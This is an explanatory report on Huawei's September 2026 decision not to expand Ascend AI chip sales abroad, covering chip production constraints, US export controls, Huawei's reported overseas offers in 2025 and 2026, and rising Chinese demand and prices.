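# Huawei's decision to hold back Ascend AI chip sales abroad, September 2026

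## Ascend chips and what is needed to make them

On 17 September 2026 Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, told reporters in Shanghai that it had no plan to broadly expand sales of its Ascend AI chips abroad. He said this was because supply still fell far short of demand in China, according to the transcript in 华尔街见闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路*. Shilov (2026) reported the news four days later for the technology site Tom's Hardware, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

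Ascend is Huawei's family of processors for training and running AI models. Chips of this type, called AI accelerators, use thousands of small arithmetic units at the same time to multiply and add large arrays of numbers, which is most of the computation in a neural network. An ordinary processor can do the same arithmetic, but far more slowly, because it is designed mainly for varied tasks in sequence.

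Training builds a model from data. Over weeks or months, the accelerators repeatedly run examples through the model, measure its errors and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights. Chips that share a training job have to keep exchanging results, so the links between them matter about as much as the chips.

Inference, or running a trained model, has two stages that place different demands on the hardware. In prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data moved. In decode, it produces the answer piece by piece and has to fetch its weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed usually limits how fast it can answer.

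### The chips on sale and in preparation

In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, his keynote at Huawei's annual conference in September 2025, Xu (2025) announced two versions of the company's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. They use the same computing silicon but different memory. The 950PR is for prefill and for recommendation systems, such as those that pick products in an online shop, and the 950DT is for decode and training. Press reports often shorten this to "PR for inference, DT for training", which is close enough for most purposes.

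| Chip | Purpose | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Training and inference; Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 | Sold out in China; more than 1,000 SuperPoDs (large linked systems) in use |
| Ascend 950PR | Prefill and recommendation | On the market in small volume |
| Ascend 950DT | Training and decode | SuperPoDs still in testing; volume supply expected around the turn of the year |
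| Ascend 960 | Training and inference, with twice the computing power of the 950 | In development; two versions due in 2027 |

The 910C entry combines two reports. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported at the end of August that the chip had sold out, and *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (TechNode, 2026) gave the number of systems. The status of the 950 is less clear. TechNode also reported Huawei's announcement that 950 supernodes (SuperPoDs) had entered commercial use, but Xu told reporters at the same conference that those with the 950DT were still in testing. These statements can both be true if the systems already in use contain the 950PR, which Huawei had planned to sell in SuperPoD servers as well as on single cards. In that case, buyers who wanted the new chip for training could not yet buy it in volume.

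### From wafer to finished processor

Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. The chipmaker coats it with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film through a mask (a step called lithography), etches the pattern into the surface and repeats the process for each layer. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical circuits, which a saw cuts into separate dies. Huawei designs the Ascend dies itself but depends on a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, to make them. For the 950, that is mainly SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

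Not every die works. Specks and flaws land on the wafer more or less at random, and a large die is more likely to catch one than a small die. In the simplest model the yield, meaning the share of usable dies, is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Yield therefore falls exponentially as dies grow. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the 910C at two logic dies (the ones that do the computing) of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 at two of about 400. Suppose D is 0.2, a number for illustration and not a measurement of SMIC's lines. The larger die then comes out clean 26% of the time and the smaller one 45% of the time. Ignoring waste at the edge, a wafer has room for about 106 of the larger dies or 176 of the smaller, which leaves 28 good ones or 79. At two dies per processor, that is enough for 14 processors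 in the first case and 39 in the second.

Actual yields can be higher than the formula predicts, because designers include spare units and switch off faulty ones. But larger dies still have lower yields, and Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank its dies when it came to rely more on SMIC.

A logic die is of little use without memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies, mounted beside the logic die and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. Stacking the dies is difficult, and few companies do it well. Tom's Hardware described HBM supply, together with packaging and bandwidth efficiency, as arguably the biggest constraint on AI accelerators at scale.

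Huawei's two versions of the 950 look like a response to that constraint. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the bandwidth of the older 910C. Huawei calls the memory in both versions HBM of its own design, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of memory. In a purported photograph of the processor, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM. The timing also fits, because when the 950PR went into mass production in early 2026, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was producing LPDDR in quantity but very little HBM. This evidence isn't proof, but the use of slower memory would explain why Huawei aimed the chip at prefill, the job that suffers least from it.

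The next step is packaging, which connects the logic dies and the HBM through an interposer, usually another piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. Lithography machines cannot print a die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power in one processor have to place several dies side by side. Each extra part makes the assembly more likely to fail. A failed package can waste good logic dies and scarce memory, so a factory with a decent wafer yield can still ship few processors.

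The finished package goes onto an accelerator card, a board with one processor and its memory. Prices in the Chinese press usually refer to these cards, not to bare chips (虎嗅网, *华为AI芯片，不够卖了*, 2026). Cards and processors go into servers, and Huawei's larger products combine hundreds or thousands of processors into one SuperPoD.

### Making advanced dies without extreme ultraviolet light

Lithography machines can print finer detail with shorter wavelengths of light. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, acknowledged in late September 2026 that China still relied on DUV while developing its own EUV equipment, according to 虎嗅网. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese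 advanced lithography machines to be ready until after 2030.

DUV machines can still make advanced chips through multipatterning. When a layer's lines are too close together to print at once, the foundry splits them among two or more masks. It prints and etches one set at a time, placing each new set in the gaps between the lines already made. Each extra pass takes machine time, so the factory finishes fewer wafers a month. It also adds a chance of error, because the passes must line up to within a few nanometres. Epoch AI judges that SMIC could push DUV further, but only with increasingly complex multipatterning that would lower throughput and raise cost and risk.

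SMIC's densest process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, fits about 224 million with the process it uses for the newest processors from Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market for AI chips. A given circuit therefore takes up about twice the area on SMIC's process, and the formula above shows that a larger area lowers yield. SMIC's customers have to choose between large dies, many of which fail, and small dies that do less. Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950.

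### US restrictions on Huawei and on China

Two sets of American rules lie behind all this, one aimed at Huawei and the other at China as a whole.

The first restrictions date from 2019, when the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist that requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling to it. Washington accused the company of ties to China's military, which Huawei denies (Fortune, 2024). The 2020 rules hurt Huawei more because they extended to foreign factories that use American technology, and so barred TSMC from making its chips (Caixin Global, 2025). Huawei turned to SMIC, and in 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor that Huawei designed and SMIC made on a 7-nanometre process. Fortune (2024) credits this achievement with cementing Huawei's technical reputation among the Chinese public.

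The second set began in October 2022 and has grown since. It restricts the sale to China of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's best, and of the equipment used to make them. In December 2024 the US government added HBM. According to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, losing access to Nvidia's high-end processors and ASML's EUV machines shaped Huawei's AI business most. Chinese companies that could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips had to look for a domestic supplier, and Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) attributes Huawei's outsize role in China's AI chip market directly to the controls. But Huawei has trouble making enough chips without EUV machines.

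Huawei also obtained foreign parts despite the controls. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix inside the 910C, years after the 2020 ban. Epoch AI attributes this to Huawei stockpiling and smuggling large amounts of both in 2024 and 2025. Huawei's 2025 sales are therefore a poor guide to what Chinese factories can produce by themselves. The 950 is a much better guide because SMIC is expected to make most of its logic dies.

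### Why Huawei links so many chips

Huawei has been fairly open about its manufacturing limits. In the 2025 keynote, Xu repeated a point from the year before, that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time", and concluded that lasting computing power had to come from the processes available there. He said Huawei had put its effort into connecting more chips because it had no access to advanced processes. He told reporters the same that day, and Caixin Global (2025) describes a growing reliance on clusters of lower-performance chips to reach a similar total computing power.

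Huawei's clusters have to make up for a wide performance gap between its chips and Nvidia's. By Epoch AI's figures, the 950DT has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Xu said the planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 56.8 times as many processors as a rival Nvidia system due in 2026 and deliver 6.7 times the computing power. By those figures, each Nvidia processor in the comparison has about 8.5 times the computing power of each Ascend.

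Adding chips helps only if they can exchange data fast enough to keep working. Huawei's first large system, the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD of March 2025, linked up to 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's comparable rack at the time held 72 processors. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD raises the maximum to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, occupying about 1,000 square metres. Cabling is a problem at that size because, according to Xu, copper carries data quickly but can connect two cabinets at most, while ordinary optical links reach further but fail too often. Huawei's solution is UnifiedBus, its own set of rules and components for connecting processors and memory, which it began developing in 2019. Xu claimed that UnifiedBus has a range of more than 200 metres and a delay of 2.1 microseconds between processors in different cabinets. Epoch AI, which is sceptical about most of Huawei's prospects, considers large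 linked systems arguably the area where the company competes best with Nvidia.

Better connections between chips do not increase the supply of chips, however. 虎嗅网 notes that Huawei's newer optical links, which save electricity, get more out of the processors a customer already has, but additional processors still have to come from the factories. If anything, linking chips this way makes Huawei more dependent on volume, because it uses several weak chips in place of each strong one. A single Atlas 950 SuperPoD at full size needs more than 16,000 working logic dies and 1,152 terabytes of fast memory.

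## Huawei's efforts to sell Ascend abroad, 2025 to early September 2026

Huawei had almost no programme of foreign Ascend sales in the spring of 2025, although Shilov's headline, which said it had shelved a "global AI chip rollout", suggests one was already under way. *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025), a Bloomberg story carried by Free Malaysia Today, described Ascend chips as largely confined to use in China. Over the following sixteen months, journalists reported Huawei plans for six other countries and for Latin America. Some were just ideas an executive mentioned in an interview, while the most advanced had a product, a launch date and local distributors. How much Huawei had to hold back depends on whether anybody signed a contract or received a chip.

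### The US warning of May 2025

Foreign companies that wanted Ascend chips had to consider US law. On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, warned that even companies outside the United States could break US rules by using advanced Chinese AI chips.

US export rules cover some goods made abroad with American technology. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) says they likely cover every advanced Chinese AI chip, because the designer uses American software, the foundry uses equipment derived from American technology, or both. If so, Huawei probably needed a US licence to send its design files to the foundry, and the foundry needed one to send the finished chips back. Without those licences, making the chip involved a violation, and General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone who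 knows of the violation from buying, selling, financing, using or servicing the chip.

BIS presumes this applies to the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It advised companies to confirm with their supplier that the licences existed, and it threatened violators with fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. For a data-centre operator that also wants Nvidia chips, losing access to American goods could hurt more than a fine. BIS made one exception, for companies that obtain a chip solely to analyse what it can do.

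BIS originally said in a press release that using certain Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. That phrase, which caused most of the controversy, was not in the guidance the release accompanied. BIS removed it within days but kept the guidance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes an updated press release on 16 May.

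The new wording probably made little difference to a foreign buyer, because BIS still addressed the guidance to "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad". Another law firm's client alert, Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion export control rule* (2025), describes the three chips as off limits to everyone, American or not. That is somewhat firmer than BIS's own text, which refers to a risk and a presumption.

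On 21 May a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that anyone who carried out the US measures, or helped to, would be suspected of breaking China's anti-foreign sanctions law. A company with business in both countries could therefore face US penalties for using Ascend chips and Chinese penalties for refusing to use them because of the US guidance.

The three chips on the list do not include the Ascend 950, which Huawei announced four months later. But BIS described the list as illustrative. Its reasoning extends to any chip above the US performance threshold from a company headquartered in China, so a buyer could not assume that the newer chip was safe.

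### Malaysia's withdrawn announcement

Six days after the guidance came out, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said in a speech on 19 May that Malaysia would be the first to activate an unspecified class of Ascend servers "at national scale". It would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026. The Chinese startup DeepSeek would also make one of its AI models available. Fortune (2025) described the project as the first deployment of Ascend chips outside China. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the full Chinese stack is here".

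The next day Teo's office retracted her remarks about Huawei without explanation. Malaysia's trade ministry then said the project was not a government initiative (The Star, *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies*, 2025). A Huawei representative told Bloomberg that the company had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia and the government had not bought any.

The project may still have had a little hardware. Teo said in the same speech that the cloud service at the centre of the launch, which belonged to a company called Skyvast, was starting with eight Ascend processors, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia's MITI says govt not involved in AI project*. Eight processors would fit in a single server, but even that number is hard to reconcile with Huawei's denial. Another company might have supplied the processors, or the speech might have been wrong.

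The larger figure is also uncertain, because Teo spoke of "units" without defining them. If she meant servers with eight processors each, the plan was for 24,000 processors. Bloomberg later described it as a deal for some 3,000 chips, a more cautious reading that better fits the quantities Huawei was offering elsewhere that summer.

### Small offers in the Gulf and Thailand

In July 2025, Bloomberg's *Huawei Seeks AI Chip Clients in Middle East, Southeast Asia* (2025) reported that Huawei was trying to export small quantities of AI chips to gain a foothold in markets that Nvidia dominated. The story relied on about half a dozen anonymous sources, and Huawei declined to comment. The financial site Advisor Perspectives (2025) also carried the full story.

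These people said Huawei had approached potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. It was offering the 910B, the predecessor of the 910C, in the low thousands, though the exact number in each pitch was unclear. The two Gulf states had recently struck deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips over several years. If each had also taken 3,000 Ascends, the total would have grown by less than 1%.

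In 2025 Huawei was not prepared to export the better 910C. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Bloomberg that supplies were too limited and that Huawei was concentrating on Chinese firms that could not get the best American chips. Xu gave essentially the same reason fourteen months later.

Huawei was instead offering foreign customers remote access to the 910C through CloudMatrix 384, a system in China built with those chips. This avoids exporting hardware, but it doesn't relieve the shortage, because processors running foreign customers' work aren't available to Chinese customers.

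None of these efforts had produced a final deal when Bloomberg published its story. In the Emirates, possible customers including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence had shown no interest. The status of the Thai talks was unclear. Saudi Arabia looked more promising, though only a single anonymous source described the talks there as advanced, including those with the Saudi Data & AI Authority (SDAIA), a government body. An SDAIA spokesperson would not comment.

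American officials disagreed about what such small offers meant. Some worried that Huawei would use them to lock in customers and ship more chips later, so they wanted to approve Nvidia and AMD sales to the Gulf quickly. Others thought that offers of a few thousand older chips showed how little Huawei could supply, and that Washington therefore had time to insist on strict security conditions. Huawei's actions were consistent with both readings, since a company that expected its output to grow would have good reason to get a few customers used to its products early, even if it could not yet serve them properly.

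American suppliers gained ground in the Gulf over the rest of 2025. In October Tareq Amin, the head of the Saudi AI company Humain, said in Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) that he had guaranteed US officials it would never buy Huawei equipment. Three weeks later the US government approved chip sales to Humain and to G42 of the Emirates, each for computing power equal to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, then its most advanced, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). Humain's promise does not show what happened to the SDAIA talks, but it suggests why a Gulf buyer would hesitate to choose Huawei. A few thousand older Ascends were a poor substitute for American chips on that scale, and buying them might have put the American supply at risk.

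### A turn towards complete systems

In September 2025 Xu said that overseas companies were now more interested in Huawei's SuperPoD architecture than in its chips, according to an interview in TMTPost's *Huawei's Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei's Rotating Chair* (2025). He seems to have been describing competitors, so the remark is weak evidence that anyone abroad wanted to buy a SuperPoD. He had just said that some overseas companies were trying to replicate the system and work out how Huawei had built it. He explained their interest by saying that they might be able to build better individual chips but still could not build a SuperPoD like Huawei's.

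On 26 December 2025 Balian Wang, the head of Huawei Korea, told a press conference in Seoul that the company would launch AI computing cards and data-centre products in South Korea in 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Launch AI Chip in Korea Next Year* (2025) identified the Ascend 950 as the likely chip. Wang said Huawei would sell the chips in clusters rather than individually, and wanted to give Korean companies a second option besides Nvidia. The newspaper reported that Huawei Korea was already discussing supply agreements with potential customers, but did not name them.

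Selling whole systems makes use of Huawei's strength in linking chips, but it requires many chips. One full-size Atlas 950 SuperPoD has 8,192 processors, almost three times the number Bloomberg reported for the Malaysian plan.

Huawei began marketing these systems globally in earnest at the Mobile World Congress, the telecom industry's trade fair in Barcelona. On 2 March 2026 Huawei (2026) announced what it called the "first global debut" of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. It also showed the Atlas 850E, a smaller system that holds 8 to 1,024 processors and runs in an ordinary air-cooled data centre. Huawei aimed both systems at telecom carriers, many of which might find the smaller one easier to accommodate. It used the fair to introduce the products to overseas customers, according to a Nikkei report cited in TrendForce's *Huawei to Show Atlas 950 SuperPoD Overseas for First Time*.

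Huawei was also selling data centre construction. It said it could have an AI data centre ready in four to six months, about two months faster than competitors, and could deliver and start up a 1,024-node cluster within 15 days, according to *Huawei's flatpack AI datacentres go global but performance questions loom* (2026). Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* called the service the Intelligent Computing Platform Service Solution and mentioned existing deployments. Such projects can't be counted as Ascend exports without more detail, because a contract to build a data centre doesn't show which processors were installed.

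The Barcelona launch at MWC 2026 was the closest Huawei came to a global launch before September 2026, but it could not yet deliver the main product. Huawei's schedule was to start selling the Atlas 950 SuperPoD and the 950DT chip inside it in China no earlier than the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Li (2026) in *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026*. Huawei's announcement named no foreign customer and gave no price or delivery date. Customers were by then using several hundred SuperPoDs, which were the older Atlas 900 type.

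### Plans for Latin America and South Korea

In June 2026 Huawei confirmed that it was studying whether to run its newest Ascend chips in its cloud and AI services in Latin America. Mark Chen, who heads its cloud business in the region, told the South China Morning Post about the plans under consideration at a technology conference in Rio de Janeiro. He declined to give a timeline and described the Ascend 950 family as "still in the early stages" of deployment in China (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

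Chen was talking about installing the processors in Huawei's own cloud for customers to use there, rather than selling chips to Latin American companies, and he did not commit to anything. Huawei had offered much the same arrangement with CloudMatrix 384, except that the hardware might now be outside China. Chen's comment about the early stages also implies that the Chinese market came first, which Xu said outright three months later.

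The South Korean plan was much further along. In early July the Korean newspaper ETNews reported that Huawei would launch the 950PR, the 950DT and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD there in the fourth quarter, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Plans 4Q26 Korea Launch of Ascend AI Chips* (2026). *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026) notes that this would be the first launch of Huawei's AI chips in the country. Huawei had reportedly chosen two local distributors, one of them its existing partner SK Shieldus, and was considering special pricing and a Korean brand name. Wang had suggested in December that Huawei might not need partner companies for supply and sales, so the choice of distributors looks like preparation for actual business.

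Huawei Korea's main argument was price. It planned to claim that the 950PR had about 2.87 times the inference performance of Nvidia's H20 at about a quarter of the cost, which would be more than eleven times as much inference for the money. But the H20 is a chip Nvidia cut down for China to comply with export controls, and South Korean companies can buy much better ones. For them, the relevant comparison is with Nvidia's H200 and its successors. TrendForce noted that the 950PR trails the H200, and Huawei was relying on its ability to link thousands of chips to compete.

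ETNews also expected resistance from customers. Industry observers mentioned local sensitivity towards Chinese technology and worries about heat and power consumption. The reported plan included no quantities or named customer. Huawei had a planned launch and a sales channel, which was more than it had in any other country, but no known orders.

### Malaysia's second project and Egypt

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Malaysian government itself was leaning towards Huawei chips for a sovereign AI project (AI infrastructure under national control) with a budget of 2 billion ringgit, or about $494 million. Stan (2026) summarised the report on 8 September in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*. Nothing was signed, and the number of chips was unclear. It can't be calculated from the budget alone, because the budget is for the whole programme.

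The chip under consideration was the 910C, which Huawei had been unwilling to export in 2025 and which had sold out in China by the end of August 2026. It was also one of the three chips BIS had named. A Malaysian order would therefore have competed with Chinese demand and gone against the US guidance. Stan said that no foreign government had yet openly chosen Chinese AI accelerators over American ones. If so, Huawei still had no publicly acknowledged government customer abroad sixteen months after Teo's speech.

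There is even less information about Egypt. *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story that The Straits Times published on the morning of 17 September, mentioned Egypt alongside Malaysia as a market that Huawei was exploring, but gave no buyer, chip or quantity. It also described Huawei as leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology. That may explain why Huawei kept courting foreign governments when it could already sell everything it made to buyers in China.

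### How much of a rollout this was

| Reported | Country and possible buyer | Hardware | Quantity | How far it got | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Malaysia: Skyvast | Ascend, model unspecified | 3,000 "units" planned; 8 processors said to be running | Plan announced and retracted; Huawei denied any sale | Free Malaysia Today; Developing Telecoms |
| July 2025 | UAE: several, including a university | 910B | Low thousands | Offer; no interest | Advisor Perspectives |
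| July 2025 | Saudi Arabia: SDAIA and others | 910B | Low thousands | Offer; talks reportedly advanced | Advisor Perspectives |
| July 2025 | Thailand: unnamed | 910B | Low thousands | Offer; outcome unclear | Advisor Perspectives |
| March 2026 | Telecom carriers worldwide | Atlas 950 SuperPoD, Atlas 850E | None given | Products on show | Huawei |
| June 2026 | Latin America: Huawei's own cloud | Ascend 950 | None given | Idea | Patrick |
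| July 2026 | South Korea: unnamed | 950PR, 950DT, Atlas 950 SuperPoD | None given | Launch planned for the fourth quarter | TrendForce |
| September 2026 | Malaysia: government | 910C | Unclear | Under evaluation; nothing signed | Stan |
| September 2026 | Egypt: unnamed | Unspecified | None given | Idea | The Straits Times |

None of these cases includes a confirmed contract, and the only Ascend processors reported to be in a specific foreign country were Skyvast's disputed eight. By comparison, the 1,000 or more 910C SuperPoDs that TechNode reported would hold at least 384,000 processors if all were full size. The 3,000 chips once planned for Malaysia would have filled fewer than eight full-size SuperPoDs.

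Some hardware may have gone abroad without publicity. The BIS guidance gave private buyers a good reason to keep quiet, since admitting they used a 910B or 910C could invite an investigation. Huawei could also have put Ascend processors into its own foreign data centres. But large sales would be difficult to hide from US officials, who were following much smaller offers closely, and they would be odd for a company that was offering foreign customers older chips because it had too few new ones. Foreign shipments were probably very small compared with Huawei's sales in China.

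"Rollout" therefore overstates what Huawei had done before 17 September 2026, although it fairly describes what the company was preparing. Huawei had gone from offering a few thousand older chips in 2025 to offering its newest chips and largest systems in 2026, and the Korean launch could have begun within two weeks of Xu's statement. Xu mostly held back sales that Huawei had not yet made. Separately, Huawei went ahead with renting out computing power and opened an Ascend 950 cloud service to overseas customers on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

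## How Chinese demand outgrew supply during 2026

Huawei had few Ascend chips to spare for foreign buyers because Chinese companies wanted more than it could make. A few years earlier, most of those companies would have bought from Nvidia. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as saying the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before export controls shut it out. By the summer of 2026, Nvidia was selling very few AI chips in China.

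### Nvidia's retreat from China

Nvidia says the US government told it in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell China even the H20, its cut-down chip for that market. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Some Chinese customers received licences that summer, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them by late August, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Sales under the licences had brought in only about $50 million by November, Game Industry Library (2025) notes in a summary of the company's accounts.

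Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November 2025 that sizable orders "never materialized", which she blamed on geopolitics and growing competition inside China (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025).

The H200 is a much better chip than the H20. Nvidia did not weaken it for China, and it belongs to the generation before Blackwell, the line that made up most of Nvidia's system shipments in mid-2026. According to 虎嗅网, the US government allowed small sales to particular Chinese customers from February 2026. But the Associated Press reported that by the time Huang had won President Trump's agreement to the sales, Beijing had switched to encouraging Chinese companies to use domestic chips.

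Nvidia (2026) reported that the Chinese government had restricted H200 sales to China and that the company could not sell all the chips for which it held licences. It took a further $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its financial year and then shipped only a fraction of what the licences allowed. In the quarter to 26 July, those shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89.0 billion data-centre revenue, or under $890 million.

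The American terms gave Nvidia little reason to push harder. Each H200 had to pass an inspection in the United States before it could go to China, so Nvidia had to import the chips first and pay a 25% tariff, none of which it could pass on to customers. It also had plenty of buyers elsewhere. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts its data-centre revenue for the following quarter at $107.6 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. Nvidia left Chinese data-centre chip sales out of its forecasts in August and again in November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

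China's shortage was therefore partly Beijing's choice. Beijing could have let in more H200s, though only as many as Washington had licensed, and Nvidia describes those amounts as small. Nvidia also says that demand for the H200 "diminished", but Chinese companies probably still wanted the chip, even though their government did not want them to buy it. Liang reported in late August that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200, and the Associated Press pointed to several recent smuggling cases as a sign of the appetite for Nvidia's technology.

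Chinese companies still bought some products from Nvidia. Direct customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong accounted for $7.9 billion of its revenue in the July quarter, almost twice the amount a year before. Nvidia sorts this revenue by the location of the customer's head office, but the goods may go to another country or another company. The total could include graphics cards for personal computers, chips for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, and parts for servers that a Chinese manufacturer builds for foreign clients. This revenue does not contradict the figure of less than 1%, but it makes Nvidia's position among Chinese companies harder to measure.

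### The orders that went to Huawei

Some of China's largest technology companies committed to Huawei's 950 chip early. Liu reported in *DeepSeek’s New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had placed bulk orders for hundreds of thousands of units before the chip's release. They were preparing for DeepSeek's V4 model, which could run on Huawei's latest processors. The orders don't show how many chips Huawei delivered, and they may overstate demand, because companies that expect a shortage sometimes order more than they need. Even so, together they were about a hundred times the size of Huawei's offers in the Gulf.

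Such orders depended on software as well as politics. Most AI developers learned to program on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and code tuned for CUDA needs reworking before it runs well on an Ascend. Liao Heng, chief scientist at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, said at the press session with Eric Xu on 17 September that software had still been a huge obstacle two years earlier, according to the transcript in 华尔街见闻. Since then, leading labs had begun writing more of their code in newer languages that give closer control over the hardware. They were less tied to CUDA because they had to learn new tools anyway.

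Liao was promoting his own company's chips, but DeepSeek's behaviour gives his account some support. On 30 September, DeepSeek published several software components for Ascend, including a package that lets programmers use the same Python interface on Nvidia and Huawei hardware. 虎嗅网 cautions that nobody can yet move a whole model across automatically, because engineers still have to tune its speed and check that it runs reliably, but the published code makes a first attempt easier. Nvidia had warned in August that its near-absence from China was helping competitors win customers and developers, and DeepSeek's release looks like an example.

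By the end of August, Huawei had sold out of the 910C in China. Buyers would normally have waited for the newer 950, but companies that wanted to train a model on Huawei hardware that summer had little choice but to use the older chip.

### What the price rises show

A second sign of shortage came on 10 September, when Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Huawei and its Chinese rivals had sharply raised their prices.

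| Accelerator card | Earlier price (yuan) | Price in September 2026 (yuan) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | About 167,000 to 208,000 in July (calculated) | Above 250,000 | 20% to 50% |
| Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 at the start of the year | Above 80,000 | About a third |
| Ascend 910C | About 90,000 at the start of the year | Above 110,000 | About 22% |

Reuters put the new price of the 950DT at about 250,000 yuan ($37,000), an increase of 20% to 50% depending on the terms of the contract. It did not give the July price, but these figures imply a range of about 167,000 to 208,000 yuan. A customer was therefore facing an extra 42,000 to 83,000 yuan per card after two months.

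The price of a 950PR card rose by at least 20,000 yuan from the start of the year. A company buying 1,000 of them would have paid at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) more, excluding servers and networking equipment. At the quoted card price, the 8,192 processors in a full-size Atlas 950 SuperPoD would cost about 2 billion yuan, roughly 340 million to 680 million more than in July. Huawei may price complete systems differently, so this is only a rough guide.

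These are also quotes, and final prices may differ. The 950DT was not due on the market until the fourth quarter, so its price was only indicative. Huawei did not respond to Reuters. Cambricon, one of the rivals, did not explicitly deny a price increase, but told a Chinese newspaper that it had not published any news of one and could not predict its future prices, according to 华尔街见闻.

Reuters' sources attributed the price increases mainly to the cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than to demand outrunning supply. Under the US controls on HBM, Chinese chipmakers had come to rely more on grey-market dealers, who typically charge several times what buyers elsewhere pay. Memory is a large part of the cost of an accelerator card, so the chipmakers' customers end up paying more. One secondary report, *Huawei raised prices for its most powerful AI chip by 60%*, attributes a still larger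 rise to demand outrunning supply.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a card sells for 200,000 yuan, of which 50,000 pays for memory. If the price of memory doubles and the chipmaker passes on only the extra cost, the card will sell for 250,000 yuan. That 25% rise is within the range Reuters reported for the 950DT, even though demand for the card and the chipmaker's profit on it haven't changed. Without knowing what Huawei pays for memory, an outsider cannot tell how much of the actual increase came from cost and how much from demand.

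The two causes are also linked, because AI companies' demand for accelerators made memory scarce. The shortage was worldwide. Even Nvidia, which buys from all three of the main HBM makers, complained of "extreme pricing conditions in memory" in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). It expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from 75% to 71% or 72% by the end of its financial year. The boom in American data centres therefore accounted for part of the price Huawei's customers paid.

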